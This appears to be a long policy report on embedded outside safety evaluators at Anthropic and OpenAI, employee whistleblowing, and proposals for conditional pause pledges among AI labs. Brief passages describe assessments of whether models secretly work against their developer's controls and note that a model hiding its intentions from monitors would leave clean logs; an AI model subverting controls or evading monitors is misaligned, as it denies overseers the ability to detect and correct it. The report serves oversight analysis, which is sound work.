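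On 22 September, OpenAI published what it wanted from safety assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company listed four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. It also wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published their findings. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use before it is fixed, but less sense for a finding that the lab broke a promise, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

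### Anthropic's arrangements

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work.

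Accenture therefore fails the letter's independence condition, which rules out other significant business with the lab. It also may not fully meet Anthropic's own criteria, under which an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture could presumably survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but its managers have an obvious reason not to upset a partner, and readers of a favourable report couldn't tell whether that had influenced the findings.

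Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the appointment. It said that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC (2026). It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

The agreement with METR is much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

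Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic fears that details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic will still generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason. METR also keeps the team's work separate, so even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see it.

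METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. METR has publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions before, after reading the full version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

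Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them.

METR's terms come close to the letter's conditions on access and openness. They offer less protection from retaliation, because the arrangement is voluntary and no regulator would stop Anthropic from ending it after an embarrassing report. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, as its three tiers show:

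| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | Nobody named so far |
| Third | Employee-like | Much like the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This review has the weakest publication rights, which is odd because the worst known error in Anthropic's risk reporting was about biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

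### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks are quite different:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
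| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks on site; no public results on models OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can correct unwanted behaviour | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

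Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If the last claim is false, the evidence for the others is much weaker, because OpenAI could have missed signs of subversion in training, testing and internal use.

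Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions that it and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to do so just because the information is unflattering. It can also redact the evidence behind a conclusion, in which case readers would have to trust Apollo's judgement.

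METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, covering the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but were still negotiating its scope when OpenAI announced the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot as an initial exercise. A longer assessment in early 2027 would examine how test results affect model release decisions, which would come closer to checking a commitment than anything in the first phase.

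#### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

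Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a serious alert for a week. Apollo can publish the story if it can find the alert in a log. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to confirm the story, readers learn only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something, and they might not learn what it was about.

OpenAI's rule gives the company a say in whether the public hears statements that might embarrass it. The rule protects against rumours, since one employee can easily be mistaken, but Apollo could deal with that by asking a second employee or by publishing the claim as unconfirmed next to OpenAI's reply.

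#### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's outside assessors have nothing like an employee's access. They are there for short pilots, can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and can talk only to certain people. He still thinks OpenAI picked four credible partners for worthwhile investigations, and gives it credit for doing so voluntarily.

His most important complaint is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was the first job on Amodei's list. A study of one training run may find a dangerous tendency in a model, but it won't show whether staff ignored an alert or skipped a test required by company policy. METR had asked for more, including the chance to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it agreed to less.

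Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps fix the models isn't well placed to judge them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team.

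OpenAI says embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, describes "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", with that access chosen for the safety claims that matter most. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company saying it is providing source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models so that assessors can find failures it hadn't anticipated. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase that supports its commitments under the White House accord.

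They may well satisfy the accord, which calls for outside assessment but not for employee-like access. They fall short of what Altman promised in September, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The kinder explanation is that OpenAI is starting small and will expand. The 2027 assessment by Transluce gives this some support, but OpenAI could easily have shown this was the plan by setting a date for the access Altman described.

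OpenAI does better than Anthropic on range, having let in four organisations to work on different problems while Anthropic has given full access to one. But METR's team at Anthropic can pursue a problem into any area that isn't off limits, which none of OpenAI's assessors can do. Anthropic's arrangement seems clearly better for finding what a lab hasn't thought to mention.

### Six people and a whole lab

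Even full access is of limited use if evaluators have too few people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Placing a team of six at each of five labs would take 30 of them, leaving fewer than 20 to develop tests and do everything else.

METR is less constrained by money than it was. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But it takes time to find people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the companies that build them, and the labs are hiring the same people.

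The Hugging Face investigation shows how limited outside review can be. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo's six people will have far more time, about 500 working days between them over four months.

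Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that even this is enough. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He thinks six people reading everything an employee can read will spend most of their time keeping up.

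Some rough arithmetic supports him. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. Suppose METR's six evaluators did nothing except read these transcripts, at 50 each per working day. They would get through 1,500 a week, or 1.5%. If they picked them at random, these would be their chances of seeing at least one transcript with a serious problem:

| Flagged transcripts that show the problem | Chance of seeing at least one that week |
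| --- | --- |
| 100 | 78% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.5% |

Evaluators who read material at random would probably find common problems but could easily miss rare ones, and a single rare problem might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They can improve their odds by searching for suspicious patterns or by asking employees who already suspect a problem, which is a strong reason to let staff speak to them freely.

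#### Who should pay

An evaluator that relies on a lab for income may soften its findings to keep the contract. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. METR avoids this by not taking labs' money, and it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

An evaluator that refuses payment may still lack full editorial control. METR assessed how far Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, as Tom's Guide reports. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. Even so, the letter would presumably favor limiting a lab to correcting errors and requesting redactions.

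A pooled fund would be better than having labs pay their evaluators directly or relying on donors. Labs would contribute according to their size, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so a lab couldn't drop one for being too critical. Who chooses the evaluators matters at least as much as who pays them, because a lab could still pick a lenient evaluator that it doesn't pay. A government could run the same system and make it compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its proposed principles for federal legislation.

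### The right to warn

In June 2024, more than two years before Amodei's proposal, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking for ways to speak about risk. TIME reported that eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and that six stayed anonymous.

In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former lab employees argued that labs knew much more about the risks than they had to disclose, which left employees among the few people who could hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements kept many employees from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and taking a large risk with AI was often legal.

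Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees* gives the wording of their requests. They asked each company to

- drop agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and not punish such criticism by taking away shares that an employee has already earned;
- create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
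- support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Labs have made the most progress on the letter's first request. In May 2024, shortly before the letter came out, OpenAI stopped making departing employees choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and losing their vested equity, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, welcomed the change but noted that the company could still fire and sue people for disclosures.

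Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive responsible for it. That covers part of the second request, but an employee who reports to an executive still relies on the company to act.

The fourth request is the hardest for a lab to accept, and no lab appears to have accepted it. Each employee would decide when the internal processes had failed, and someone with poor judgement might publish details that help an attacker steal a model. But without it, an employee who has tried every internal channel must stay silent or risk losing their job.

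Embedded evaluators could avoid much of this problem. An employee could tell an evaluator about a danger without publishing anything, and the evaluator could check the claim and decide what the public needs to know. This works only if employees can approach evaluators without asking the company first. Anthropic's terms with METR encourage these conversations, but Apollo's terms with OpenAI discourage them because an employee who isn't on the approved list would have to raise the concern with the company listening.

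### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

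OpenAI disputes their account. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them. It announced the four agreements about a month later.

Nobody outside can settle this without knowing what the three shared and with whom. Both accounts could be largely true, because an employee who gives an evaluator useful information may well break a confidentiality rule, and the company can then truthfully say that it enforced the rule. In that case the disagreement is about whether the rule should have covered sharing information with evaluators.

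Altman's pledge might have prevented the dispute if OpenAI had carried it out by then, because telling an evaluator with employee-like access about a problem would be much like telling a colleague. Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had promised.

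The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to talk and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is plausible because staff can see that people who worked closely with evaluators lost their jobs. They don't know exactly which conversations were the problem, so their safest choice is to say as little as possible.

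OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing anything about the three cases. It could publish a list of what staff may tell assessors and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest conversation that stays within that list. Assessors could ask for such a promise as a condition of their work.

### What an evaluator inside can and can't verify

Embedded evaluators would be most useful for settling factual questions. With enough access, they could check whether the safety filters are on, whether the lab ran the tests its policy requires, and whether a training run has really stopped. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said nothing publicly for three weeks. An evaluator with the right to publish could have announced the restart within days.

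Outside evaluators could also resolve disputes between a lab and its former staff. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI's safety team, said the company had not kept its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety. Altman responded by reaffirming the promise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The public heard two incompatible accounts and could not tell which was true. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's computing records could probably have found out in a few days.

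Whether a model is safe is a different sort of question, because evaluators mostly have the same imperfect methods as the lab. If a model can hide its intentions from Anthropic's monitors, METR will see the same clean logs. An evaluator can show that a lab's argument for safety is weak, as METR did in May, but it can't provide a strong argument if nobody knows how to make one. A report that finds nothing wrong should therefore state what the evaluators looked at and how likely they were to notice a problem, though some labs will be tempted to quote only the conclusion.

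Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can do for the industry. METR's team at Anthropic might discover a flaw in a test environment that OpenAI also uses, but the team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues. Unless the agreement allows urgent warnings to other labs, the evaluator could know about a danger at another lab and have to wait for publication before telling anyone.

Evaluators can't make a lab stop either, but they can give it better evidence about whether its rival has stopped. Some labs would pause if they were confident that the other had paused, but a blog post isn't enough evidence for that. A team of evaluators inside the other lab could provide it if they had access to the lab's computing records and permission to publish what they found.

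## Pledges to stop if the other labs stop

If outsiders could confirm that a lab had stopped training, its rivals could afford to promise that they would stop too. In a joint stopping pledge, a lab promises to halt some of its work on condition that the other labs halt theirs. People have proposed several versions:

- A lab says it will stop developing frontier models if every other major lab does.
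- All the labs stop whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability in a model.
- Each lab lengthens the gap between its releases in step with the others.
- Researchers, not their employers, promise to walk out once enough people at every lab have promised the same.

All of these try to spare a careful lab from falling behind alone.

### The demand to Demis Hassabis

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, an activist and former AI researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He was supporting Guido Reichstadter, who was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so".

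Hassabis came fairly close a few months later. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked whether he would back a pause that everyone joined, and he answered "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). He was giving an opinion, which doesn't commit Google DeepMind to anything. At a march in London the next month, protesters called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to match his answer, according to PauseAI (2026), one of the groups involved.

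Trazzi then organised marches in San Francisco to put the same demand to the chief executive of every major lab. Nearly 200 people came in March 2026. On 11 July about 400 marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them were mainly worried about rents or layoffs, but the narrow demand also brought in people who would not otherwise have come. Sloan, who took part, wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general, and liked that this one had an objective the companies could conceivably meet.

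None of the companies responded to the marchers directly. The closest any lab has come to the pledge is a passage in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The company wrote that, given systems to verify what other labs were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, correctly objects that expecting to do something isn't the same as committing to it. Anthropic only forecast its own behaviour, so it could keep training after everyone else had stopped without breaking its word.

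### Why signing is cheap and keeping the promise may not be

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. A conditional pledge removes that reason for refusing. A lab that signs keeps training until all its rivals have signed, so if one rival refuses, the labs that signed have lost nothing.

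A lab can have reason to sign the pledge and then break it. In the two-lab example, with the loss from a disaster set at 200, both labs do better if both pause than if both race, so both have reason to sign. But once one lab has stopped, the other gains 17.5 by racing alone, so each also has reason to restart in secret. Without enforcement, the pledge works only where each lab prefers a joint halt to racing alone.

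Enforcement can make up for weaker preferences. A joint promise needs a smaller penalty than a lone one, provided somebody can detect cheating. In the example, a lab would keep to a joint halt if it expected to lose more than 17.5 by cheating, compared with the 30 needed to hold it to a lone pause while its rival races.

If two labs each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep that promise forever without stopping. Trazzi's 2025 demand avoids this problem because its condition is only that the other companies agree to halt. Anthropic's statement doesn't clearly avoid it. The simplest solution is to make the promise depend on signatures and set a common stopping date, such as the fourteenth day after the last lab signs.

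A single refusal also blocks the whole pledge. If each lab independently had the same chance of signing, these would be the chances that all of them signed:

| Chance that each lab signs | Three labs | Five labs | Seven labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 21% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 70% |

Real labs don't decide independently. A lab might be embarrassed to be the only one holding out, which would make the last signatures easier to get. But the last lab to sign knows that its signature will stop its own training, so signing is no longer a low-stakes decision for that lab.

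### Stopping when any lab finds a danger

A lab that sees no reason to stop today might still agree to stop if somebody discovers something alarming. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out such a scheme for the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
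3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer locks the model down, works out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Work resumes when a safety threshold has been reached, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so participants would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models. That would be a large sacrifice for a company whose business depends on open models.

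Waiting to stop until a model becomes dangerous has some advantages over stopping immediately. More people can support it, since it doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing. Researchers can also spend the pause studying a model that is actually dangerous instead of a weaker stand-in. But labs can game a complicated condition more easily than a simple one, and tests may miss the moment when a model becomes dangerous.

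Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, from one that needs no agreement at all to one that needs a new law:

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who tells the other labs | Who decides when to restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | The developer, by publishing its results | Each lab for itself |
| Contract between labs | The labs, through financial penalties | The developer | The labs together |
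| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They like the voluntary version least. They think the law should eventually require pauses, but that a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help and what labs might accept. Each lab would sign a separate agreement with the auditor, which would run the same tests on all of them. They also wanted the Frontier Model Forum to require its members to promise to pause. The Forum's 2025 agreement provides for something like the notification in the third step, but it covers sharing information, not pausing.

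#### Weaknesses of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they had no empirical evidence that coordinated pausing would help, because nobody had tried it. They also acknowledge leaving three important terms undefined: how badly a model has to do to fail, which other models count as similar, and how safe is safe enough to resume.

The first of these has become more pressing now that Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether its best models have crossed a threshold. A scheme that starts when a model clearly fails a test doesn't cover that situation. The labs would need to agree in advance what to do when the auditor can't tell. The cautious rule would be to pause until the auditor can, but that might stop most frontier work for a long time.

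Labs might also abuse the trigger. A leading lab could exaggerate a danger to hold up its rivals. If each lab had its own auditor, a lab that was behind might want its auditor to find a failure, so that the other labs would have to wait while it caught up. Alaga and Schuett think transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would make such abuse risky, since several teams would probably have to know about it.

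If labs pause large training runs but keep improving their methods, capabilities could jump suddenly when the runs resume. Suppose better methods alone make training three times as effective each year. After a one-year pause, the first large run would be three times as effective as the last one before the pause. Restricting research on methods would prevent this, but some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make the model more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power that labs can use for safety work during a pause.

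Contracts would be hard to enforce. In many countries a court won't readily force a company to stop training, so a lab could break the agreement and pay the penalty. Tying penalties to revenue would help deter this. Cloud providers could also refuse to supply computing power to a lab that should be pausing, though this wouldn't affect Google, which runs its own data centres.

They thought the worry about China catching up was overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason no longer holds, because Chinese labs now have plenty of incentive. The other two reasons, that pauses would be short and that export controls limit China's supply of chips, are still somewhat persuasive.

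OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was roughly this scheme without the coordination, since its rivals had no duty to pause similar models.

### Longer gaps between releases

Labs that won't stop might agree to release models less often. Under one proposal, each lab would delay its next frontier release by two weeks, then lengthen the gap by two weeks after every release, until it reached perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. A lab that had been releasing a model every six weeks would have gaps of 8, 10, 12 and, under the 24-week limit, 14 weeks, so it would release four models in the first year instead of eight. If one lab broke the agreement, the others could shorten their gaps again.

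Supporters compare this to nuclear arms control, in which rivals have accepted gradual limits more readily than sudden ones. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its limits. Supporters also argue that Chinese labs would give up little, because a delay of a week or two is small compared with how far behind they already are.

Release dates are public, so anyone could check whether a lab kept to the schedule. But the schedule wouldn't limit what a lab trains or how it uses its models internally. A lab could spend the extra weeks using its best unreleased model to build the next one, and the gap between the models it had and the models the public knew about would grow.

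### Researchers who promise to walk out

In May 2026 an online proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, suggested that lab staff make the pledge instead of their companies. Each researcher would promise to stop work on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed the same promise. They could take unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety work.

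The idea came partly from biologists who were working towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms) and voluntarily stopped because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The proposal does not specify N or K. It would start by surveying lab employees on whether they would sign any version and what would put them off.

If enough lab employees were interested, a website would collect the pledges. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The site would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, but would publish a running count for each lab under a code letter, which would give signers some warning before they had to act. The seven labs listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

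Choosing N is difficult. Suppose 27 people have signed at one lab, 98 at another and 125 at a third. If N is 25, the pledge takes effect, but a lab with thousands of staff could probably manage without 27 of them. If N is 100, a walkout would hurt much more, but the first two labs fall short, so nobody walks out. A share of the people who run the largest training projects would probably be a better threshold than a headcount, though it would also make the signers easier to identify.

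Employees take a risk as soon as they sign a pledge, whereas a company gives up little until its pledge takes effect. The site would have to confirm where people work without their employers finding out, and the proposal has no reliable way to do this. Employees who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas, which tie a worker to an employer, would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might also have to worry about their government. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October probably made staff more nervous about these risks.

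A walkout might also slow research less the later it happens. One commenter worried that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers. The reply was that labs still need their researchers, but that their chance to have a major impact may be ending. The rising share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads also suggests that labs may come to depend less on researchers.

The proposal could do some good even if nobody ever walked out. If hundreds of people said they would give up their pay to slow the race, politicians would have better evidence of alarm than a petition provides. The proposal suggests that if hardly anyone signed, the case for letting the industry regulate itself would be weaker. That argument isn't very strong, because staff might not sign if they feared for their visas or distrusted the website, and outsiders couldn't tell why they hadn't signed.

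By contrast, the lab employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), committed its signatories to nothing. Its 1,386 signatures showed that many staff wanted the option to slow down, but it only asked the US government to support work on the tools to do so. In September, protesters in San Francisco went further and urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs, according to Mediafax's *Extincția este pe masă*. A person who resigns alone doesn't know whether anyone will follow. The conditional pledge would remove that uncertainty, and the survey would show how many people it was holding back.

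### What a lab would have to spell out

A chief executive who said "we'll stop if everyone else does" would leave almost all the terms of the pause undecided. According to Felstead, Anthropic's essay acknowledges this and says that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that, when the essay came out, labs had no way to confirm that their rivals had stopped, no agreed thresholds and no body with the standing to call a pause.

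A lab could still publish the terms it would accept. These are examples of what it might write:

| Term | Vague version | Version that others could hold it to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to join | "Every major lab" | Seven named companies, plus any other that trains a model above a stated amount of computing power |
| What stops | "Frontier development" | Training runs above a stated size, reinforcement learning on the lab's best models, and the use of those models for AI research |
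| Who checks | "Credibly" | Embedded evaluators at every lab, with access to computing records and permission to publish |
| When it starts | Not stated | Fourteen days after the last company signs |
| When it ends | Not stated | After six months, unless all the labs renew it, or as soon as the evaluators report that one has restarted |

Which labs have to join should depend partly on how long the halt lasts. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Dario Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Hassabis has estimated that Chinese labs are about six months behind. If those estimates are right, a six-week halt could leave out a lab that was three months behind without letting it take the lead. A year-long halt would have to include that lab and the leading Chinese labs. A lab that wanted its pledge to take effect could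 therefore start with a short halt that requires only a few other labs to join.

A pledge can easily define too narrowly what work must stop. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and other research during its August pause, so a rival might reasonably have concluded that it had not stopped. Any definition based on computing power would also need regular updating as training methods improve.

The hardest term to agree on is probably when the pause ends. A fixed date is clear, but labs might wait for it and change nothing. A milestone, such as being able to show that monitors catch nearly all sabotage, gives them a reason to solve the problem. But somebody has to decide whether the labs have met the milestone, and every lab that has stopped will want the answer to be yes. Pachocki chose a milestone for the common limits he proposed in November, but he didn't specify the first limit or when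 it might take effect, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

### Would every lab stop without governments?

During the hunger strike, Mikhail Samin told Trazzi that he was asking for the wrong thing. Samin thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major AI companies would agree to halt unless the US government told them to, so a promise from Google DeepMind would only communicate the company's position. He suggested instead asking the company to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

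Events since then mostly support Samin. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, more agreement than Trazzi could have expected a year earlier. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump still stood in the way of a coordinated slowdown. The labs that paused chose their own times and terms. Even Trazzi's group turned to government that month. Its march on 17 September, which asked San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency, drew about two dozen people (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

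Governments might well be able to bring about a pause that the labs can't. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group argue that states could keep up a global pause on frontier training for a decade or more. States would halt production of chips that can train models, while allowing chips that can only run approved models. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, so the plan relies on controlling a few suppliers. Training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. If states did this, a lab would have to stop whether or not it had signed a pledge.

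Defenders of the demand don't really dispute that the condition is unlikely to come true. One replied to Samin that this makes the demand clever, because Google DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, and the campaign would get a major publicity win. Another thought that hunger strikes are about publicity and symbolism anyway.

Because the pledge is easy to make, it is also a weak signal. A lab that would welcome a joint halt and a lab that is sure its rivals will refuse can both sign it, and outsiders can't tell them apart. A refusal is more informative, because a lab that won't make even a conditional promise may want to keep going after everyone else has stopped. People would be right to ask about that, though the lab may also have an innocent reason, such as legal advice about competition law.

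The signal seems to have had a modest effect so far. Campaigners used Hassabis's answer to press other chief executives, and Anthropic made its own conditional statement five months later. But Anthropic attributed that statement to how fast AI was speeding up its research, and there is no sign that the protests prompted it. The summer's hacking incidents probably did more than the protests to make lab leaders talk about slowing down.

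A lab can make the signal stronger by asking for a rule that would bind it. Amodei did this on 30 November, when he urged Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous models. Samin had wanted something similar from Google DeepMind. Such a request is more useful than a conditional pledge because Congress can act on it without waiting for seven companies to agree. A pledge can also support legislation, since a lab that had published detailed terms for a halt would give legislators something to copy and would find it awkward to lobby against a law that imposed the same terms on everyone.

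### Closing one lab as a warning

Some people think a lab should stop without waiting for the others. They would like a leading company to shut down and announce that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe and won't risk building something that kills everyone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a more cynical point when he responded to the employees' petition in July. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

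Supporters of closing a lab argue that giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would show that the company meant what it said about extinction. Governments might pay attention, and labs that say they would slow down if others did would have one fewer rival to blame. Supporters don't claim that closing would probably produce good laws or an agreement between labs, only that it has a better chance of doing so than racing while doing some safety research on the side.

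Critics reply that the most careful lab would be the one to close, and its safety research would end too. The lab could instead spend all its remaining money on safety research and on getting other labs to cooperate. Much of that research doesn't need the newest models, and the lab might negotiate access to its rivals' newest models. That seems better than closing at once, though the lab would have no new revenue from better models and its staff could leave for competitors.

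People might also misread the warning. If a smaller lab closed, many would assume that it had run out of money and was making excuses. That explanation would be less plausible for OpenAI or Anthropic, because investors value them so highly. Investors are also an obstacle. One supporter believes that Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can weigh its mission against profit. But Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, the largest in history, gave it many more shareholders who might sue.

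Anthropic objects that if one lab stopped, the front-runner would change but wider deliberation would still not happen. That is too confident, since nobody knows how governments would react if one of the two leading AI companies shut itself down. But the lab could try this only once. If Congress held hearings but took no further action, the lab would have lost its influence, and its rivals would be hiring its researchers and renting its computing power.

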